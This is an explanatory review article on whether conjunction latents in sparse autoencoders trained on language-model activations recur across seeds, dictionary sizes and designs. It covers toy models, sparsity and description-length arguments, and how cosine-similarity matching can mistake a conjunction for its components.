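# Do conjunction latents in sparse autoencoders recur across seeds, dictionary sizes and designs, and what does recurrence show?

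## What is a conjunction latent, and why does it matter whether it recurs?

A language model turns each token of a text (a word or a piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, which each layer of the model rewrites. These intermediate lists are called activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study them to work out what the model computes. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rebuilds each activation from a few active units out of a large dictionary. Many of these units, called latents, have a readable meaning. One may fire on Arabic script, another on strings of encoded data. A conjunction latent fires only when two things hold at once, for instance when the token is "the" and the text is about physics. Such a latent might reflect something the language model does, or it might be a by-product of the SAE. One way researchers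 have tried to find out is to train the SAE again and see whether the latent comes back.

### From activations to latents

Most work with SAEs starts from a linear picture. An activation is a list of $d$ numbers, or a point in $d$-dimensional space. Each property that the model represents has its own direction in that space, and the activation is a weighted sum of the directions of the properties present. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the example of the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". Its activation should contain a direction for tennis, one for each player, one for a decisive victory and a few more. The thousands of properties that the headline lacks contribute nothing.

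A model usually has far fewer dimensions than properties to represent, so it cannot give every property a direction perpendicular to all the others. The superposition hypothesis is that the model uses overlapping directions instead, and that this works because only a few properties are active at a time. Superposition makes single neurons hard to interpret. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

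An SAE looks for the directions themselves. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe it as two steps. The encoder turns an activation into a sparse code, and the decoder turns the code back into an activation:

$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(E\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{a})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = D\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation and the code $\mathbf{z}$ is a list of $m$ numbers, one for each latent, where $m$ is the dictionary size. The matrices $E$ and $D$ hold the encoder and decoder weights, and $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are constant offsets. The function $\sigma$ sets most of these numbers to zero and lets none fall below it. Each column of $D$ is the decoder direction of one latent, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its strength, to produce the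 reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. A latent therefore has two halves: the encoder weights that decide when it fires, and the direction it contributes when it does. Training adjusts both to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{S}(\mathbf{z})$$

The squared distance measures the reconstruction error, $\mathcal{S}$ is a penalty on codes that are not sparse, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active per token.

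SAE designs differ mainly in how they keep L0 low. The older design passes the encoder's output through a ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, and adds an L1 penalty on the sum of the latent activations. TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest values for each input. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a batch of inputs, so the number of active latents can vary between tokens but averages $k$. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, sets anything below it to zero, and penalises the number of latents that stay active.

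Much of the literature uses "feature" both for the SAE's units and for the things the SAE is supposed to find. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, distinguish a latent, which is a learned encoder-decoder component, from a feature, which is a property of the model that a latent may or may not capture. Smith (2024), in *The "strong" feature hypothesis could be wrong*, considers a stricter sense of "feature", a linear direction that has a specific function in the model. Every SAE has latents by construction, so it takes experiments to establish whether a given latent corresponds to a feature.

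### Six latents or nine

The standard illustration comes from Leask and colleagues. Imagine a network that represents coloured shapes, with three colours (red, green, blue) and three shapes (circle, square, triangle). In the simplest case the activation for a blue square is just the sum of two directions:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{blue square}} = \mathbf{c}_{\text{blue}} + \mathbf{s}_{\text{square}}$$

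A small SAE can represent all nine objects with six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two latents. A larger SAE can instead have nine latents, one for each combination. The decoder direction of its "blue square" latent points along the sum $\mathbf{c}_{\text{blue}} + \mathbf{s}_{\text{square}}$, and a blue square activates only that latent. Both dictionaries reconstruct all nine activations perfectly, but L0 is 2 with six latents and 1 with nine, so a training objective that rewards sparsity favours the larger dictionary.

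A conjunction latent fires only when two separable properties are present together. A "blue square" latent, for example, has the components "blue" and "square". In one of the dictionaries that Bricken and colleagues trained on a one-layer language model, over a hundred latents are candidates, because each responds mainly to the word "the" in a different kind of text.

In that definition, "separable" means that either property can occur without the other, as blue and square can. A comma, by contrast, is always a punctuation mark, so "punctuation" and "comma" are parent and child. The usual test for such a pair, as *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) describes it, is to take the tokens on which the child latent fires and measure the share on which the parent fires too. *Tree SAE* finds that this test also accepts pairs with unrelated meanings, and adds a condition on the decoder directions.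 "Blue" and "square" would fail the usual test whichever was treated as the parent, provided the data contain enough blue circles and red squares.

A comma latent can look like a product conjunction, such as "blue square", if one examines only its decoder direction. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that when a dictionary has no general punctuation latent, the decoder direction of each specific punctuation latent includes the punctuation direction. The comma latent then amounts to "punctuation mark and comma", but it fires exactly where "comma" alone would, because every comma is a punctuation mark. To identify a product conjunction, one therefore has to check that each part occurs without the other, as well as that the decoder direction breaks into parts.

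Researchers have names for three things that can happen to the simpler latents. In feature splitting, several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace a broad latent from a small one. For example, latents for commas, full stops and question marks replace a punctuation latent. In feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues (2024) named in *A Is for Absorption*, the broad latent remains but doesn't fire on some cases that a narrower latent covers. For example, the punctuation latent fires on every punctuation mark except commas, because a comma latent fires on those instead. In feature composition, separate features merge into one latent, as when "blue" and "square" become "blue square".

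These names overlap in the example of coloured shapes. When the dictionary grows from six latents to nine, the "blue" latent splits into "blue circle", "blue square" and "blue triangle", and the "square" latent splits into "red square", "green square" and the same "blue square". The "blue square" latent is therefore a product of splitting and also a composition of "blue" and "square". If the SAE instead keeps its six component latents and adds only "blue square", then in the sparsest arrangement "blue" and "square" do not fire on blue squares. This is absorption, with the same case missing from two broad latents. Bricken and colleagues found that latents in real dictionaries also both split and merge from one size to the next, so the pattern of refinement is more complicated than a tree.

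### Three things a "blue square" latent could be

Suppose an SAE trained on a real model has a "blue square" latent that fires only on blue squares. What has the SAE found?

A conjunction latent may be a direction that the model computes and uses. A network can have sound reasons to represent a pair of features as a unit, and Olah (2023) gives one in *Distributed Representations*. If a network has one neuron for each combination of colour and shape, a later neuron can use a single weighted sum to pick out black circles and white triangles while ignoring black triangles and white circles. It cannot do this with separate colour and shape neurons, because whatever weights it gives them, the scores of the two wanted objects add up to the same total as the scores of the two unwanted ones, so no threshold can separate them.

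Bricken and colleagues make a related argument about "the" in physics. If a model represented the word and the topic independently, its output scores would add a boost for words that tend to follow "the" to a boost for words that tend to occur in physics. A separate direction for the pair lets the model predict the next word more precisely. They thought their model probably used such directions to some extent, but said the L1 penalty might also have pushed their SAEs too far towards such latents.

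The latent may instead be shorthand for two separate features that often occur together in the data. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025) gives the example of four objects, blue and red squares and circles, in a model whose later layers use colour and shape independently. An SAE with four latents should still learn the four combinations, because that takes one active latent per object, while describing colour and shape separately takes two. Apollo's researchers distinguish features of the activations, which help explain the statistics of a layer, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. In their example, "blue square" is a feature of the activations but not of the model. Peng and colleagues compare this to someone who looks out of the window every day at a tree beside a sidewalk and, having to describe the view with a tiny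 vocabulary, might coin the word "sidewalktree". The word is a reasonable summary of that view, but it isn't evidence that trees and sidewalks are one thing. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, suspected that many of the latents for "the" in particular contexts were of this kind.

"Blue square" may still be one arbitrary choice among equally good decompositions. Many different codes can rebuild the same activation, as *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) stresses, and sparsity is the rule for picking one, but it can leave ties. If the nine objects are equally common and the dictionary of six component latents has one spare slot, the spare latent can take any of the nine combinations. Each choice lowers the average number of active latents from 2 to 17/9, or about 1.89, without hurting the reconstruction. Whether the slot goes to "blue square" or "red circle" then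 depends on where training started.

Something like this may be common in practice. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, suggest that when a latent fails to reappear in a new run, the new SAE often represents the same region of activation space with a different set of axes. The axes can vary only to a limited extent. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), only reordering or rescaling the latents leaves an SAE exactly equivalent, but within a group of latents that fire together, the axes can sometimes change and leave it approximately equivalent.

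A shorthand and an arbitrary choice are both dictionary artifacts, meaning they exist because of the SAE's objective or its training data and don't correspond to anything the model computes or uses. They differ in that the statistics of the data determine a shorthand, while an arbitrary choice could have come out differently on the same data.

The difference matters for explaining or controlling a model. If later layers use colour and shape separately, an explanation built from nine conjunction latents misidentifies the parts of the mechanism, even if every latent has a clear label. Apollo's researchers warn that this could mislead people even in a modest use such as monitoring, because the latents may lack a clean causal relationship to what the model does.

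### Why recurrence looks informative

Examining the latent more closely does little to distinguish the three cases, because in all of them it fires on the same inputs and so gets the same top examples and the same label. Showing that a property can be decoded from the activations is not enough either. Olah notes that a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, would easily detect "red" in a network that has one neuron for each colour and shape pair, although that network has no feature for red.

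Retraining offers a different sort of evidence because it changes the SAE and leaves the language model as it was. The smallest change is a new seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights. If those weights alone determined that the spare slot went to "blue square", a new seed should often assign it to something else. A new dictionary size or design changes more, including the number of latents available and the pressure towards sparsity, which would determine whether a shorthand is useful. But a direction that the model itself computes is in the activations whichever SAE is trained on them, so a good SAE should find it again.

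Bricken and colleagues reasoned this way in 2023, when they compared dictionaries from two separately trained models. They wrote that latents that recur are probably more than artifacts of dictionary learning, "or at least" that the process produces them in some consistent way. Recurrence also matters in practice because a researcher's description of a latent from one run may not carry over to another run if the latent has no counterpart there.

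Later researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same kind of comparison. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that SAEs differing only in their seed learn different sets of latents, and concluded that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activation space rather than a universal list of the features the model uses. Peng and colleagues found that many latents persist as dictionaries grow, and took this as evidence that language models have a set of basic features, which larger SAEs recover more completely.

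## Why would training produce a conjunction latent that the model does not use?

Neither the reconstruction term nor the sparsity term in an SAE's training loss measures what the language model does with an activation. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the sparsity term is only a proxy for interpretability. If a conjunction latent lowers the loss, training can therefore produce it even if no later layer uses the conjunction. Whether it lowers the loss depends mostly on how its two components occur in the data.

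### What one pair costs

Take two features with perpendicular directions $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$, each of length 1, and suppose both are active at strength 1. Two component latents rebuild the activation $\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}$ exactly, and each fires at 1, so the L1 penalty is 2. A conjunction latent can rebuild it alone:

$$\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b} = \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

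The fraction is the latent's decoder direction, scaled to length 1. SAEs with an L1 penalty usually fix this length because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions. The latent fires at $\sqrt{2}$, so L1 falls from 2 to about 1.41 and L0 from 2 to 1, with no loss of accuracy.

A conjunction latent makes the SAE's code sparser only if the component latents stay inactive. If "blue" and "square" still fired alongside "blue square", three latents would be active instead of two. A one-layer encoder can keep the component latents inactive, as commenters on Till's post worked out. The latent for "A without B" takes the strength of A minus the strength of B, the latent for "B without A" does the reverse, and the latent for "A and B" adds the two strengths and subtracts a threshold. After the ReLU, only one of the three is active. This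 requires the encoder and decoder to differ, because the "A without B" latent has encoder weights that point away from $\mathbf{b}$, while its decoder direction is $\mathbf{a}$. That may be why tying the encoder and decoder weights removed absorption in *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*.

The saving also depends on A and B staying in steady proportion. If A has strength $s$ and B has strength $t$, a single latent along the diagonal leaves a squared error of $(s-t)^2/2$, which is zero when the strengths match and 0.125 when they are 1 and 0.5. Peng and colleagues proved that if at most $K$ features are active on any input, and every combination of $K$ features occurs with freely varying strengths, then no well-behaved dictionary, however wide, can reconstruct every activation exactly while always using fewer than $K$ latents. Training averages the loss over inputs and tolerates some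 error, so a conjunction latent can still lower the total loss when the proportions are only roughly steady.

Covering combinations can also take more latents than covering their components. With $n$ colours and $n$ shapes, an SAE needs $2n$ latents to cover the components and $n^2$ to cover the combinations. For two of each, both counts are four, but for ten of each they are 20 and 100. The loss doesn't directly penalise the number of latents, but a dictionary has a fixed size, so a latent used for a combination can't be used for anything else.

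### How a common pair can displace a rare feature

Till gives an example of how this competition for places could produce a conjunction latent. An SAE has three latents, and there are three features to learn. Features 1 and 2 are common and often occur together, while feature 3 is rare. Ideally, the SAE would learn one latent for each feature. It may instead learn "1 alone", "2 alone" and "1 and 2 together", and leave out feature 3.

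The trade is easy to put in numbers. Let features 1 and 2 occur together on a share $p_{12}$ of inputs and feature 3 on a share $p_3$, all at strength 1 and in perpendicular directions. The conjunction latent saves a penalty of $\lambda(2-\sqrt{2})$ each time the pair occurs. Leaving out feature 3 costs a squared error of 1 each time it occurs, less the penalty $\lambda$ that its own latent would have incurred. Ignoring the slight shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes, the conjunction wins the place when

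$$\lambda\,(2-\sqrt{2})\,p_{12} > (1-\lambda)\,p_3$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the pair has to occur about fifteen times as often as feature 3. Differences that large are common in language, where some words and topics occur thousands of times as often as others.

A fourth latent solves the problem if features 1 and 2 always occur in the same proportions. If they don't, the SAE may use the extra latent for another mixture, such as mostly feature 1 with a little of feature 2, and feature 3 will still be missing. Till doubted that tuning the penalty would help, because a weaker penalty reduces the sparsity that makes the latents readable.

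As a remedy, Till proposed an extra penalty on decoder directions that lie close together, reasoning that "*the* in mathematics" and "*the* in physics" share a component and so must point in similar directions. One commenter checked an SAE for the language model GPT-2 small and found that its latents were much less perpendicular to one another than random directions would be. Shared components would produce that pattern, but so would overlap among the model's own features. Another commenter tried the penalty on a one-layer model, where it lowered the reconstruction score only from 0.846 to 0.828 at about the same L0. The trial did not establish whether the resulting latents were components.

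### A toy model and its critics

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested the idea on a network with inputs they had constructed. Each input contained one feature from the set $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and one from the set $\{y_1, y_2\}$, and all four pairs were equally common. The network compressed these inputs into two hidden dimensions, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ as opposite directions on one axis and $y_1$ and $y_2$ as opposite directions on the other. They then trained SAEs on the two-dimensional activations, five for each setting. A latent along an axis would represent a component, and a latent along a diagonal would represent a pair such as "$x_1$ and $y_1$".

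When the two features in an input always had equal strength, the SAEs strongly preferred the diagonals. Only one of the five runs shown in detail found any of the original features. When the strengths varied independently, the SAEs learned the diagonals even more cleanly, at almost every learning rate and penalty weight. A few runs did find original features, but other runs with the same settings reached a lower loss with diagonals. Till's penalty on similar directions didn't help, because the four diagonals are at the same angles to each other as the four axes. When 75% of the inputs contained just one feature, more SAEs found the original features, but many still did not, and no setting was reliably better.

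The comments below the post contain a serious objection. The SAE is trained only on points in a plane, not on the original inputs, and nothing in the plane marks the axes as the original features. With equal strengths, every point lies on one of the two diagonals, so the pairs are the natural description of the data. One commenter made the same calculation as above, in which features of strength $A$ give a sparsity penalty of $2A$ with axis latents and $\sqrt{2}A$ with diagonal latents. Anders accepted this and agreed that with such data "the SAE isn't really learning 'composed features.'" Anders added that, after another month of attempts, two sets of mutually exclusive features no longer seemed the best way to study the question.

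The commenter said much the same of the data with independent strengths, reasoning that the diagonals are the principal directions of a square filled evenly with points. But such a square varies equally in all directions, so it has no principal ones. The L1 penalty, however, is lower on average along the diagonals. For a point with strengths $s$ and $t$, it is $s+t$ along the axes and $\sqrt{2}\max(s,t)$ along the diagonals. If both strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the averages are 1 and about 0.94, while L0 is 2 in both cases. So here the choice of pairs does come from the sparsity penalty, and a 6% reduction was enough to produce it.

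The same calculation gives a different result when 75% of the inputs hold a single feature. The sparsity penalty then averages about 0.63 for axis latents and about 0.77 for diagonal latents, so the objective should favor the components if the SAE reconstructs accurately. The pairs that persisted there look more like failures of training than results of the objective. Till had already noticed, in the runs with equal strengths, that the SAEs missed the best solutions even by their own objective, and suspected that such tiny networks get stuck easily.

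The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that an SAE can learn pairs than that SAEs trained on language models usually do. With two features in each set, the SAE also needs no more latents to represent the pairs than to represent the individual features. Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to learn the individual features as the sets grew and each pair became rarer, except perhaps when two features almost always occurred together.

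### When there are too many combinations

A dictionary of conjunction latents can also be less sparse than a dictionary of component latents. Suppose there are two sets of nine features, and three features from each set are active at a time. A dictionary of 18 component latents has 6 active on each input. A dictionary of 81 conjunction latents, each firing whenever both of its components are present, has $3 \times 3 = 9$, so a well-tuned SAE should learn the components.

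In general, with $k$ active features from one set and $l$ from the other, the comparison is between $kl$ latents and $k + l$. Conjunctions are sparser only if one of the sets has a single active feature, and two from each set gives a tie. The coloured shapes, with exactly one colour and one shape per object, are thus the most favourable case for conjunctions. (In principle three of the nine conjunction latents would be enough to rebuild the activation, if each took a different feature from each set. But the encoder computes each latent's score separately and has no ready way to agree on such a pairing.)

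Training also favors keeping components separate when they often occur alone. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with their example of the word "sidewalktree". Someone who has only that word and sees a tree in a field needs a second word to cancel the sidewalk, and ends up with "nosidewalk sidewalktree" where "tree" would have been enough. Their proof that SAEs recover a model's basic features therefore assumes that, for any two features, each is sometimes active without the other.

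None of this shows what the model uses. A model could store 81 combinations because its later layers depend on them, and the 18 components would still give an SAE a sparser representation.

### Is the conjunction worth its bits?

L0 is a crude measure of simplicity, because it counts the latents that fire and ignores how many there are to choose from. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed description length instead: the number of bits it takes to send the latents' activations to someone who holds the decoder. For a dictionary of $D$ latents it is at most roughly

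$$\text{DL} \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

where $B$ is the number of bits for the strength of one active latent and $\log_2 D$ is the number needed to specify which latent it is. Doubling the dictionary adds one bit for every active latent, so width now has a price.

Their test case is an SAE that can represent two on-off features A and B in either of two ways. It can learn a latent for each. Or it can learn three latents that never fire together: "A without B", "B without A" and "A and B". The three-latent version always has the lower L0, by exactly the share of inputs on which A and B occur together. Its description length is lower only if A and B are sufficiently correlated. A latent that is on with probability $p$ takes $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits per token, and adding these up gives the following when A and B are each present on 10% of tokens:

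| A and B occur together on | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens (chance level) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% of tokens | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

The break-even point here is about 2.5%, which is 2.5 times the chance level. Below that point, a training objective based only on L0 will add an "A and B" latent even though it makes the description longer.

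The researchers also tried the criterion on images of handwritten digits. Among SAEs with equal reconstruction error, the sparsest had latents that looked like whole digits, while the one with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes that several digits share. The second result is the one we would want, but the criterion helps only when a researcher uses it to choose between finished SAEs, because the usual training loss has no term for description length. The criterion also wouldn't remove every artifact, since two features that the model handles separately may still be correlated enough in the data for a conjunction latent to shorten the description.

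### Which pairs of latents can last

The calculations so far compare whole dictionaries. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) instead asked which relations between latents can exist in a dictionary that no small adjustment would improve. The answer is a condition on the angle between the latents' directions and on what each latent does while the other is off.

For two latents it works like this. Divide the strength of latent 2 by its average over all inputs and subtract 1, so that the result is $-1$ whenever the latent is off. Call this $u_2$, and let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between the two decoder directions. Now look only at the inputs on which latent 1 is off. The pair can be stable only if

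$$\min_{z_1=0} u_2 \;\le\; -c \;\le\; \max_{z_1=0} u_2$$

and the same must hold with the latents swapped. Roughly, each latent has to cover enough of its range while the other is off.

Independent sparse features easily meet the stability condition. Suppose two latents fire independently, each on 10% of inputs and at a constant strength. When latent 1 is off, latent 2 is sometimes off ($u_2 = -1$) and sometimes on ($u_2 = 9$). Every possible value of $-c$ lies between those two, so the latents are stable at any angle. This is why a sparsity penalty doesn't merge every pair of latents it could. Even strongly correlated features can meet the condition if they are sometimes off together and each sometimes fires strongly alone.

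Two latents that are never off together are more likely to fail the condition. When latent 1 is off, latent 2 is always on, so $u_2$ never reaches $-1$. If their directions are similar, $-c$ is close to $-1$ and falls outside the range. Such latents explain much the same data, so the SAE can merge them with little increase in loss. Dorrell trained two-latent dictionaries on artificial data of these kinds, and the latents mixed the two underlying features only where the condition predicted it.

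The extreme case is a child latent that fires only when its parent does. "Labrador" is always off when "dog" is off, so $u_2$ is always $-1$ there, and the condition holds only if the two directions are identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain both latents. Splitting and absorption avoid this conflict by turning the overlapping latents into latents that never fire together.

A "blue square" latent is related in the same way to a "blue" latent that fires on everything blue, so an optimal dictionary cannot contain both. It either has no "blue square" latent or has a "blue" latent that does not fire on blue squares. Both arrangements are possible. Latents for "blue but not square", "square but not blue" and "blue square" never fire together, and they satisfy Dorrell's version of the condition for mutually exclusive latents as long as some inputs are neither blue nor square. The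 condition thus explains why, when a dictionary has a conjunction latent, the latents for its components tend not to fire on the conjunction, but we have to calculate the loss to find out which arrangement has the lower loss.

Dorrell tested an SAE for GPT-2 small on the kind of text it was trained on and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents. The test is lenient, because a single token on which the child fires without its parent can be enough to pass, but the same SAE did produce violations on computer code and on French and German text. For example, one latent responds to foreign words in English prose, and on French text it fires so widely that an ordinary grammar latent fires only on tokens where the first latent also fires. So the relations between latents fit the training data specifically. Dorrell acknowledges that the theory's condition is necessary but not sufficient,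 and that the theory ignores the constraints a real encoder imposes.

### Designs without an L1 penalty

Most newer SAEs have no L1 penalty, but they are under a similar pressure. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied BatchTopK SAEs, in which the researcher sets L0 directly. They built data from five features, each active 40% of the time, so an average input had two active features. Feature 0 tended to occur with each of the others. An SAE with L0 set to 2 learned all five features perfectly. When they set L0 to 1.8 and started the SAE from the correct dictionary, training moved it away from that dictionary. The latents for the other four features each took on a portion of feature 0's direction. In data where feature 0 tended to be absent when the others were present, these latents took on a negative portion instead.

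If feature 0 usually accompanies feature 1, an SAE with too few active latents can reduce its average reconstruction error by adding some of feature 0 whenever feature 1 appears. In a larger experiment with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained with only 5 active latents had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. JumpReLU SAEs behaved broadly the same way, and their latents overlapped least at the correct L0.

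These mixtures are not quite conjunction latents, because a latent for feature 1 that has absorbed part of feature 0 may still fire on feature 1 alone, and only its decoder direction looks like a combination. But they have the same cause, a limit on active latents together with correlations in the data. They may also be common, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found signs that L0 should be around 200 in SAEs for two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, whereas many published SAEs have an L0 below 100. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also doubt that description length can be used to find the right L0 for a dictionary of a given size, because the method compares only SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error.

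### The same artifact in every run

In the earlier dictionary with one spare place, the starting weights mattered only because all nine coloured shapes were equally common. Suppose instead that blue squares make up 20% of the objects and the other eight combinations 10% each. A "blue square" latent then lowers L0 from 2 to 1.8, while a latent for any other combination lowers it only to 1.9. So every run that finds the best dictionary will learn "blue square", even if the model keeps colour and shape entirely separate.

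The experiment with L0 set to 1.8 shows directly that good initial weights don't prevent an SAE from learning the wrong dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local optimum, so training won't settle on it whatever the initial weights. They didn't prove that all runs end in the same wrong dictionary, but in their toy data the mixtures followed the correlations between the features. The data and the loss are the same for every seed, so a conjunction latent that exists only because of them can recur as reliably as one that the model computes.

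## How do researchers decide that two dictionaries contain the same latent?

The order of an SAE's latents is arbitrary, so latent 500 in one run need not correspond to latent 500 in another. Researchers need a rule for pairing latents to tell whether one such as "blue square" has recurred. Under most rules, two latents match if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. That threshold excludes chance matches very well, but it does not distinguish "blue square" from its components, "blue" and "square".

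### Comparing directions

The simplest rule is maximum cosine similarity. For each latent in dictionary A, compute the cosine between its decoder direction and every decoder direction in dictionary B, and keep the largest value. If all directions have length 1, this is

$$m_i = \max_j \; \mathbf{d}_i^{A} \cdot \mathbf{d}_j^{B}$$

and latent $i$ has a match if $m_i \ge 0.7$. The rule is cheap and works for dictionaries of different sizes. It is also many-to-one, so the result can depend on which dictionary comes first. If four latents in A cluster around one latent in B, all four have a match in B, but only one latent in B has a match in A.

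The Hungarian algorithm avoids this double counting. For two dictionaries of equal size, it pairs each latent in A with a different latent in B so that the sum of the pairs' cosines is as large as possible. Some pairs may still have low cosines, so researchers then apply a threshold.

In practice the two rules nearly agree. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the sets of latents that each rule matched and found an overlap of 0.978, where 1 means the sets are identical. Paulo and Belrose also found that the Hungarian algorithm pairs most latents with their nearest neighbour.

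Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule for their main results. They run the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions, and they count two latents as shared only if both runs pair them and both cosines are at least 0.7. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) applied both kinds of rule to SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. In one standard setup, 48% of latents had a decoder match above 0.7, but fewer than 2% passed the stricter rule. A reported recurrence rate therefore means little unless the matching rule is also given.

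With more than two runs, one can score each latent separately. Gerasimov and colleagues train $N+1$ SAEs that differ only in their seed, choose one as the anchor, and estimate the reappearance probability of each anchor latent as

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\,\max_j \; \mathbf{d}_i^{(0)} \cdot \mathbf{d}_j^{(k)} \ge 0.7\,\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 if run $k$ contains a match and 0 if it doesn't. They call a latent stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. In their main experiment $N$ is 95, so a stable latent has a match in at least 91 of the other runs and an unstable one in at most 4. When they raised the threshold for a match, the stable share fell and the unstable share rose for every SAE design, but the order of the designs stayed the same.

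### Why 0.7 is a weak test for conjunctions

Two unrelated directions almost never reach a cosine of 0.7. In 512 dimensions, the cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.044, so the 0.7 threshold is about 16 standard deviations from zero. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, checked this by randomly rotating one of two dictionaries, which preserves the angles between its latents but destroys any correspondence with the other dictionary. After the rotation, no latent had a match above 0.7.

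Such a baseline matters more for average similarity scores, which have no threshold. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, with limited training, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the similarity between two dictionaries is still within 1.5% of the value for random dictionaries.

But the direction of a conjunction latent is not random with respect to its components. With $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ again as perpendicular directions of length 1, now for "blue" and "square", the cosine between the "blue square" latent and "blue" is

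$$\mathbf{a}\cdot\frac{\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}}{\sqrt{2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.707$$

The cosine with "square" is the same, so a "blue square" latent in one run counts as a match for both a "blue" latent and a "square" latent in another.

Uneven mixtures also match at least one of their components. Any non-negative mixture of the two components, scaled to length 1, has the form $\cos\varphi\,\mathbf{a} + \sin\varphi\,\mathbf{b}$ with $\varphi$ between 0° and 90°. Its cosine is $\cos\varphi$ with "blue" and $\sin\varphi$ with "square", and at least one of these is always 0.707 or more.

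An equal mixture of three perpendicular components has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.577$ with each component, which is too low for a match. Its cosine with an equal mixture of any two of them is $2/\sqrt{6} \approx 0.816$, which is high enough, so "large blue square" would match "blue square".

Matching latents by similarity can greatly overstate how much two dictionaries share. The dictionary of six component latents for coloured shapes and the dictionary of nine combination latents have no latent in common, but under maximum cosine similarity every latent in each has a match in the other. One-to-one matching can still pair all six component latents with combinations, leaving three combinations unmatched. Similarly, if one run learns "blue square" and every other run learns only "blue" and "square", the "blue square" latent gets a reappearance probability of 1.

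Checking the encoder may not help either. Suppose the "blue square" latent has encoder weights along $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}$, so that a blue square scores 2 while a blue circle or a red square scores 1. With a threshold of 1.5, the latent fires only on blue squares. The encoder weights of a plain "blue" latent point along $\mathbf{a}$, so the encoder cosine is 0.707 again. (If the "blue" latent comes from a dictionary that also has a "blue square" latent, its encoder weights may point away from $\mathbf{b}$, and then the encoder condition does reject the pair.)

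Lowering the threshold to 0.5 makes the latent fire on everything that is blue *or* square. Its encoder and decoder directions don't change, so it still matches the "blue square" latent with a cosine of exactly 1. Comparing directions misses the difference between "and" and "or" because that difference is in the encoder's constant offset.

These figures assume perpendicular components, which put the cosine only slightly above the 0.7 threshold. If "blue" and "square" have a cosine of $c$, a conjunction that weights them equally has a cosine of $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$ with each. That is 0.74 when $c$ is 0.1, but it falls below the threshold when $c$ is below $-0.02$. So in a real dictionary, some conjunctions would match their components and others would narrowly miss.

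A higher threshold would avoid most of these false matches but lose some real ones. Paulo and Belrose describe two latents from different seeds that both respond to percentage signs and have a cosine of 0.75. They found that cosines mostly fall into a high group and a low group, so the exact threshold probably matters little for the average latent. The threshold matters for conjunctions because their cosines with their components fall between these groups.

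### Comparing when latents fire

Researchers also run both SAEs on the same held-out text and correlate the two latents' activations across tokens. This works even when the SAEs come from different language models, where cosine similarity between decoder directions is not meaningful because the directions lie in different spaces. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) used the method to compare latents across models in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*.

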